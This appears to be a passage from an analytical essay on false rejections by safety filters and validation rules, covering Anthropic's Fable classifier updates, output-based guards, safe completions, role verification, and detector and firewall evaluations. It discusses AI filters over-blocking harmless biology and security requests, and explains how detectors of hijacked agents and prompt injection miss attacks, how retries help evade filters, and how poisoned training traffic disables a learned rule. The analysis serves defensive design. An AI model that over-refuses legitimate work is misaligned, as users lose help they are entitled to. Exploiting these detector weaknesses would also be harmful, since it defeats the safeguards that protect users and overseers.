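| 7 August | New policy and retrained classifier for biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September (Fable 5.1) | New policy and more precise classifier for cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |

For the biology update, Anthropic rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the policy and retrained the classifier. Users should now get Fable's own answers when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. If nearly every biology request fell back before, an 85% reduction means about 15% still do. The policy still blocks many of these on purpose, in subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular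 design.

The 60% figure also combines the effects of an improved classifier and a policy change. Anthropic began to let Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers are more likely to have only that form. Since the new policy allows requests that the old one correctly blocked, the filter would have intervened less often even if it had become no more accurate.

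In a separate test of defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5 had, but more than did Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two less capable Anthropic models. The language model chose the sessions using Anthropic's own policy, so the test measures how well the filter follows that policy, though security workers might define defensive work differently.

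Neither percentage shows how often the filters are wrong. A 60% reduction could take a false-rejection rate from 10% to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%, and users would notice the first change much more than the second.

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares them on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, where Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards made little difference to users on this benchmark, but the gap could also be small because the fallback model solved many of the blocked tasks.

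### The case for accepting false rejections

Anthropic argues for broad filters because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. Such a person would probably describe the work as ordinary research, and the same steps can serve either research or weapons development. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. If a classifier can't tell the two purposes apart, it has to block both or allow both, and allowing one harmful request could contribute to a catastrophe.

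Anthropic said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filters. Despite his complaints, Suiche thought it was right for a company to start with strict limits and relax them gradually. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also called the biology and security filters very sensitive, but said Anthropic was within its rights to use them.

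Luta Security objects that stricter filters slow down the people who defend computer systems, because routine coding and debugging are their daily work. This objection is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, since a software flaw found early can be fixed before anyone exploits it. It also exposes a tension in the argument for fallbacks. Blocking Fable hinders attackers more when Opus 4.8 is much worse at the task, but it then also does more damage to legitimate work. When Opus is nearly as good, both effects are small.

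The safety argument doesn't justify every block. Nobody can make a weapon from an explanation of how cancer rumours spread, so blocking that question protected nobody directly. The only defence of the block is that Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such questions from dangerous ones. That defence weakened once the August update showed that a more precise classifier was possible.

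### Judging the answer instead of the question

A filter that checks only the question has to block it whenever the answer could be harmful. But a model asked something harmful may refuse on its own or reply with a warning, and neither response needs blocking. Li and Zhan designed OutGuard to block only harmful answers.

OutGuard's training data consists of a model's answers to harmless and harmful questions. Five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. OutGuard learned to accept ordinary answers, refusals, and replies that warn or discourage the user. It has a small classifier for each of several layers of the model. Each classifier reads the activations for every word of the answer and gives more weight to the words that seem to matter, since most words in a harmful answer are innocuous. The classifiers then decide by majority vote.

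These are the results with LLaVA 1.6 on new examples from the training datasets:

| Filter | Safe answers blocked | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| QGuard | 100% | 0% |
| HiddenDetector | 70.6% | 6.3% |
| LoD | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| LoD, retrained with OutGuard's labels | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% | 5.5% |

The older filters look worse here than they would to a user. If LoD blocks a harmful question that the model would have refused anyway, the user loses nothing, but Li and Zhan count this as blocking a safe answer. LoD also improved greatly once they retrained it with the new labels, so most of the gain came from redefining what the filter should accept rather than from OutGuard's design. But the retrained LoD missed many more harmful answers than the original.

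The comparison is fairer on XSTest, where every question is harmless. With LLaVA, OutGuard wrongly rejected 58.4% of the questions, compared with 70.8% for the retrained LoD and 74.0% for HiddenDetector. Even OutGuard's rate is far too high for a service people use every day.

Judging the model's answer also can't resolve the hardest cases in biology, because correct instructions for growing a virus are the same whether the reader wants to make a vaccine or a weapon.

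### Safe partial answers

A model can also answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. OpenAI used this approach, which it calls safe completion, in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues described the training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Each answer gets a score for helpfulness and a score for safety, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

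Suppose someone asks how much current it takes to light a firework. With invented scores, three possible answers might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a circuit design | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General safety advice, and where to find the manufacturer's instructions | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

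When training rewards only refusal or full compliance, the model has to guess whether the user is honest. If training also rewards safe partial answers, the model can give one without guessing. In its own comparison, OpenAI reported that models trained this way were more helpful. They were also safer, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and their unsafe mistakes were less severe. However, a professional who needs the figures that a partial answer leaves out still has to get them elsewhere.

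### Access by verified role

The text of a request often can't show who sent it, so a company can check that separately. Anthropic does this through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. An approved biologist gets a version of Mythos with looser biology filters, while the other safeguards stay in place. Mythos can then answer her question about a virus, while the same question from an unapproved user can fall back to a weaker model.

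The check has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type that they are a doctor. Anthropic also stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse by people it has approved.

Verified access helps legitimate experts whose work is blocked by the policy itself, a problem that a better classifier can't fix. Most of these experts waited months for it. Anthropic announced a biology programme in June, but in August it still described Fable as unusable for professional biology research and drug development. By September it had enrolled its first life scientists, but only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

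The application process can also reject valid applicants. An independent security researcher or a biologist at a small foreign university may have the same need as someone at a large American company but find it harder to prove. Someone who edits a security architect's résumé or reads a blog post about hacking has no professional role to verify, so only a more precise filter will help them.

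## How strict a rule should be, and how to test it on other people's work

Anthropic defended its broad biology filters by weighing blocked research against the risk of a catastrophe. The same comparison works for any rule, and putting numbers on both sides can show when a rule does more harm than good.

### The cost of a rule

The average cost of a rule's mistakes, per input, is:

cost = q × (1 − sensitivity) × A + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity) × R

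Here q is the share of inputs that are invalid, A is the loss from a false acceptance, and R is the loss from a false rejection. The first half of the formula covers invalid inputs that the rule accepts, and the second half covers valid inputs that it rejects.

Suppose 5% of a shop's orders are fraudulent, and the shop loses £10 whenever it turns away an honest customer. It can choose between two fraud checks, both with a sensitivity of 0.99. With these invented figures, the cost per order is:

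| Policy | If each accepted fraud costs £500 | If each accepted fraud costs £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Check with a specificity of 0.98 | £0.44 | £0.22 |
| Check with a specificity of 0.70 | £3.10 | £2.88 |
| Accept every order | £25.00 | £2.50 |
| Block every order | £9.50 | £9.50 |

In the last column, the check with a specificity of 0.70 costs more than no check, even though it catches 99% of the fraud.

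Blocking everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it costs (1 − q) × R. Accepting everything costs q × A. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

A / R > (1 − q) / q

In Salas's transfer test, 23 of the 30 packets were invalid, so the right-hand side is 7/23, or about 0.3. Blocking every packet would therefore do less harm than accepting every packet, even if accepting a bad one did only a third as much harm as blocking a good one. If 5% of packets were invalid, blocking them all would do less harm only if accepting a bad one did more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

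A and R are hard to estimate, partly because different people bear them. USCIS lost very little when it returned a form with a blank field, but one applicant's son faced deportation as a result. An office that counts only its own losses will choose a stricter rule than one that also counts the applicants' losses.

### Rules tuned on the wrong mix of inputs

How strict a rule should be also depends on what share of inputs are invalid. Suppose accepting an invalid input does ten times as much harm as rejecting a valid one. The rule should then block any input with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being invalid. Suppose also that 30% of invalid inputs come from unfamiliar senders, compared with 10% of valid ones.

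If half of all inputs are invalid, an input from an unfamiliar sender has a 75% chance of being invalid, so the rule should block it. If only 1% are invalid, the chance is about 3%, and the rule should let it through. A team that tuned its rule on the first mix would block far too many valid inputs in the second.

This happens easily, because test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of programs that look for signs of hijacking in an AI agent's actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

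Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors. One gave an attacked session a higher score than a harmless one in 87.9% of random pairs. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one. If half were attacked, about 80% of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates. When 2% of sessions were attacked, the share of alerts that were correct also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

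### Moving a threshold or improving the rule

Loosening a rule's threshold means rejecting less valid work but accepting more unsafe work, and tightening it does the opposite. A better rule can reduce both errors by using more information or by using the same information better.

The OWASP Core Rule Set shows the difference. It is a free collection of patterns that website firewalls use to recognise attacks. Each pattern that matches a visitor's request adds between 2 and 5 points, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5. A separate setting, the paranoia level, determines how many patterns the firewall uses. Core Rule Set's *Paranoia Levels* describes four:

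| Level | Intended use | False alarms to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any website | Hardly any |
| 2 | Sites with real user data, such as a shop | Some |
| 3 | Online banking | Many |
| 4 | An organisation's most valuable systems | A very large number |

The levels are a rough version of the cost formula, since a bank has more to lose from a false acceptance than a hobbyist does. Level 1 also let some attacks through in a test reported in *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), missing 109 of 901 attempts at SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a form field.

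Setting the level too high can also leave a site less safe. Core Rule Set warns that owners who don't deal with the false alarms may turn off the whole rule set, much as Meta's engineers silenced their data alerts.

In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) compared how well the paranoia levels caught SQL injection attacks. They adjusted the threshold at each level until the firewall blocked 1% of harmless requests, then counted the attacks it caught. They also replaced the hand-set points with weights that a simple statistical model learned from examples.

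| Level | SQL injection patterns in use | Attacks caught with hand-set points | Attacks caught with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.55% | 99.35% |

With hand-set points, adding patterns made the firewall worse. The new patterns also matched harmless requests, so the threshold had to rise to keep false rejections at 1%, and more attacks got through. Learning the weights solved this because unhelpful patterns got little or no weight. Some even got a negative weight because they were more common in harmless requests. At level 1, learning the weights made no difference, probably because the 20 patterns didn't carry enough information.

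These results may not transfer to a new website. Scano and colleagues drew their training and test requests from the same collection, and half of the requests were attacks.

How strict a check is also depends on what the program does when the check doesn't finish. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports on a prompt-injection detector that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The detector ran out of space on 39% of attacks but only 3% of harmless texts. The system treated an unfinished verdict as "harmless", so it caught only 55% of the attacks. Treating it as "harmful" would have caught the attacks on which the detector ran out of space, but would also have rejected a few more harmless texts.

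### Tests that discourage valid applicants

A more accurate test can still turn valid applicants away if it takes too much effort. Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, built a mathematical model of this problem in welfare programmes. In the working-paper version, Kleven and Kopczuk (2008) distinguish three errors:

- An eligible person doesn't apply.
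- An eligible person applies and is turned down.
- An ineligible person applies and gets the benefit.

In the model, the government measures how poor someone is with a random error, which it can reduce with more interviews, documents and forms. Averaging four independent tests, for example, halves the random error of a single test. But each test takes the applicant time and money. If a benefit is worth $1,000 and applying costs $400, a person who only weighs the average gain will apply if the chance of success is above 40%. If extra paperwork raises the cost to $600, the chance must be above 60%. Eligible people whose test results are unreliable, perhaps because they struggle with the language, are the first to give up.

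The government has a fixed budget and wants to give at least a minimum benefit to as many eligible people as possible. It chooses the size of the benefit, the eligibility limit and the amount of testing. If the budget is small, the government can spend all of it on eligible people. If the budget is larger but still can't cover everybody, the best programme makes all three errors.

Kleven and Kopczuk prove that the government should not exclude every ineligible person, even though it still could. Slightly loosening the eligibility limit in the best programme that excludes them all would let in many more eligible people and very few ineligible ones. The best programmes combine a generous limit with demanding tests. In the main simulations, the cost of applying was between 35% and 65% of the benefit.

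The model doesn't justify every burdensome form. The government in it ignores the hardship of applying, and Kleven and Kopczuk offer the model to explain real programmes rather than to identify the fairest one. Complexity also has to produce better information, and the USCIS rule against blank fields rarely did.

The first error is easy to miss because people who never apply don't appear in any count of rejections. To include them in the cost formula, an organisation has to count each eligible person who gave up as a false rejection.

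### Coding agents under an unfamiliar security policy

Companies often apply one security policy to all software, including AI agents doing work that the policy's writers never considered. To measure how much this hinders agents, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, with and without restrictions based on common company practice. Under the strictest policy, an agent had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only 205 approved internet domains. The researchers left off 21 domains that the tasks' own solutions used, to avoid fitting the policy to the tasks.

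Each task has a reference solution known to work. Under the strictest policy, 39 of the 89 solutions failed. The researchers found a permitted solution for 32 of these tasks. The other seven were impossible, in most cases because the instructions required changing a protected part of the system.

| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
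| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% |
| All 82 solvable tasks | 72.5% | 65.1% |

Nearly all of the loss fell on the 32 tasks whose reference solution the policy had blocked. A company could therefore learn a lot about a new policy by testing it on work already known to be good, before applying it to any agent or employee. The policy also raised the average cost per task across all 89 tasks, by 16% for the least affected agent and 167% for the most affected.

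Some of the benchmark's tests also rejected valid work under the policy. One task asked agents to build a database program, but its test looked for the program only where an administrator's account would search, so every attempt failed. After Davidovich and colleagues made the test also look in the folder named in the instructions, 80.6% of the attempts passed.

Not every block was a false rejection, since a company may have good reason to protect its system folders. Davidovich and colleagues measured the disruption the policy caused but not how many attacks it would stop, so their results supply only the second half of the cost formula.

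### Inputs from independent authors

A test is weak evidence of how a rule will treat other people's work if the rule's author also wrote the test inputs, as Salas's transfer test showed. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another team's. None could tell attacks from harmless sessions better than chance, though one kind of detector was right in 99.6% of random pairs when its training and test data both came from the second benchmark.

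Made-up inputs can be misleading even when there are plenty of them. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that watches a website's traffic, writes a rule for what each form field may contain, and scores each rule by the amount of evidence behind it. Rules with high scores blocked none of 108 made-up valid values. But when the researchers tested one high-scoring rule on more realistic usernames, some containing separator characters, it blocked 28 of 43.

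Tests can also alter known valid inputs in ways that can't change their meaning, as Xin did with mathematical answers, or send unfamiliar but permitted values, as GREASE does. These methods take less effort, but they find only the faults somebody thought to test for, so they don't replace tests on outside authors' work.

Some people have to write independent inputs and others have to judge them, which took hundreds of hours in the repair of SWE-bench Pro. If the team asks outsiders for examples, an attacker could submit a harmful input labelled as valid, hoping that the team loosens the rule to accept it. Someone other than the contributor therefore needs to check the labels.

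### Separate sets for calibration and testing

Calibration means choosing a rule's settings, such as its threshold, using examples with known answers. Testing the rule on the same examples would hide any overfitting.

Small calibration sets make thresholds less reliable. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* set thresholds so that detectors would block 1% of harmless queries, but it had only 150 such queries, so each threshold depended on one or two borderline examples. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold that worked best on their calibration data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold copied from one version of the detector to the next could be badly wrong.

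The test set also has to be fairly large. About 370 valid inputs would have to pass without a rejection to show, by the standard used for Salas's packets, that a rule's specificity is above 99%. After any repair, the team needs new inputs for the next test.

The main drawback of keeping two sets is the extra data required. Keeping them doesn't by itself help an attacker, but a leaked test set would reveal which attacks the rule misses.

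### Results for each source

A rule can have a low average rejection rate and still reject nearly all the work from one source. *WAPP* reports that the learned rules blocked 12.6% of legitimate inputs overall on one practice website. Across that site and another, they blocked no legitimate inputs in fields with a fixed format, such as ID numbers, but blocked 33% to 47% of those in free-text fields.

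Sensitivity can vary just as much. Shire and Kim found that DistilBERT caught nearly all the attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in programming text. Their word-based model blocked 25.2% of harmless legal text.

Dividing the results by source leaves fewer inputs in each group. If 300 valid inputs come evenly from ten sources, each source supplies only 30. Even if the rule accepts all 30, it could still reject up to 12% of valid inputs from that source in the long run. A team may have to collect more examples from small sources than their share of traffic suggests.

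Unlike reporting results by source, using a looser rule for a trusted source can help an attacker. For instance, Core Rule Set mentions the option of a lower paranoia level for visitors from the site's own country. An attacker could get that lower level by renting a server there.

### A period of logging without blocking

Before a new rule blocks anything, it can run on real inputs and record what it would have blocked. The Core Rule Set has a setting that lets a site's firewall block requests using only the level 1 patterns while also running the level 2 patterns and logging their matches. The site's owner writes exceptions for the false alarms and then turns on blocking at level 2.

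A riskier way to try a higher level is to raise the blocking threshold during the trial. Core Rule Set calls this bad practice because it lets in attacks that the site used to stop. The objection is weaker for a site that has never had a firewall. The netnea tutorial *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* starts new users with a threshold of 10,000. Each match adds at most 5 points, so a request would need at least 2,000 matches to be blocked. Users then lower the threshold gradually as they gain confidence.

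If USCIS had spent a few days recording which forms the blank-field rule would reject, without returning any, it would have seen the problem before anyone lost a filing date.

But someone has to read the log and decide which blocks were mistakes, which can take many weeks at paranoia level 4. The log also doesn't show which invalid inputs the new rule would accept, so the team still needs to test the rule's sensitivity separately.

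During the trial, an attacker faces only the old protection. If an attack is already under way, the delay may do more harm than the false rejections it prevents. An attacker who knows about the trial could also send harmless requests that resemble a planned attack, hoping the owner will write an exception for such requests.

### Contracts written with the supplier

People who supply data often know about valid values that the receiver has never seen, such as the location code "GER" in the PrismaDV example. If suppliers write the part of the contract that describes their data, such values are less likely to be left out.

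Software teams also use consumer-driven contracts, in which the receiver lists only what its program needs. The supplier tests its data or software against that list before each release. A sales report might need an order's date and amount but not its country. Its contract wouldn't mention countries, so orders from Canada would pass. If the supplier renamed the amount field, the test would fail before anyone received the data.

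There is little direct evidence on how many false rejections such contracts prevent. PrismaDV's results support starting from the receiver's needs, since its checks caught far more harmful deliveries than Deequ's.

Suppliers can also make a rule too lax, because the receiver usually pays for bad data. The danger is greater when software learns the rule from whatever arrives. *WAPP* reports what happened when malicious requests got into the traffic used to learn a rule for usernames:

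| Malicious share of the training traffic | Attacks the rule then accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |

An attacker who supplied about one in 100 training requests could disable the rule completely. In a pilot test, poisoned rules still accepted every valid username, so an owner watching only for false alarms would not have noticed the problem. Filtering the training traffic made the rule block the attacks again, but the rule then rejected 12 of 15 valid usernames.

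Writing a contract together takes time on both sides. It can work between two departments, or between a company and its main suppliers, but a public website can't negotiate with each visitor.

### Return for correction

When a rule finds a fault, it can return the input with an explanation instead of rejecting it for good. Salas tested this in another part of MATRIX. An AI agent's plan left out a required fact about a supplier. MATRIX named the missing item, allowed one revision and checked the new plan before any work began. The agent corrected the plan in all three runs. In a second test, it supplied missing evidence that a task was finished, again in all three runs. These were small, artificial tests, and the three runs repeated the same scenario. If no attempts remain, MATRIX refers the case for review.

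Returning rejected work for correction doesn't make a rule more accurate, but it reduces the harm of a false rejection. In the shop example, suppose a false rejection costs £2 instead of £10 because customers can clear it up. If each accepted fraud costs £50, the check with a specificity of 0.70 is now worth using, because it costs about £0.60 per order, compared with £2.50 for accepting everything.

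This works only if the sender can make the correction and doesn't lose anything important in the meantime, such as a filing date at USCIS.

Explaining exactly why something was rejected helps an honest supplier provide a missing document, but it also shows a hacker which word to change to get past a filter. Each retry gives the hacker another chance. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% over three attempts and 40% over ten. A security filter may therefore work better if it limits attempts and sends disputed cases to a person without giving the exact reason.

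The rule also has to check every corrected version as thoroughly as the first. MATRIX once failed to do this, so Salas now has it repeat its checks whenever an agent submits new evidence.
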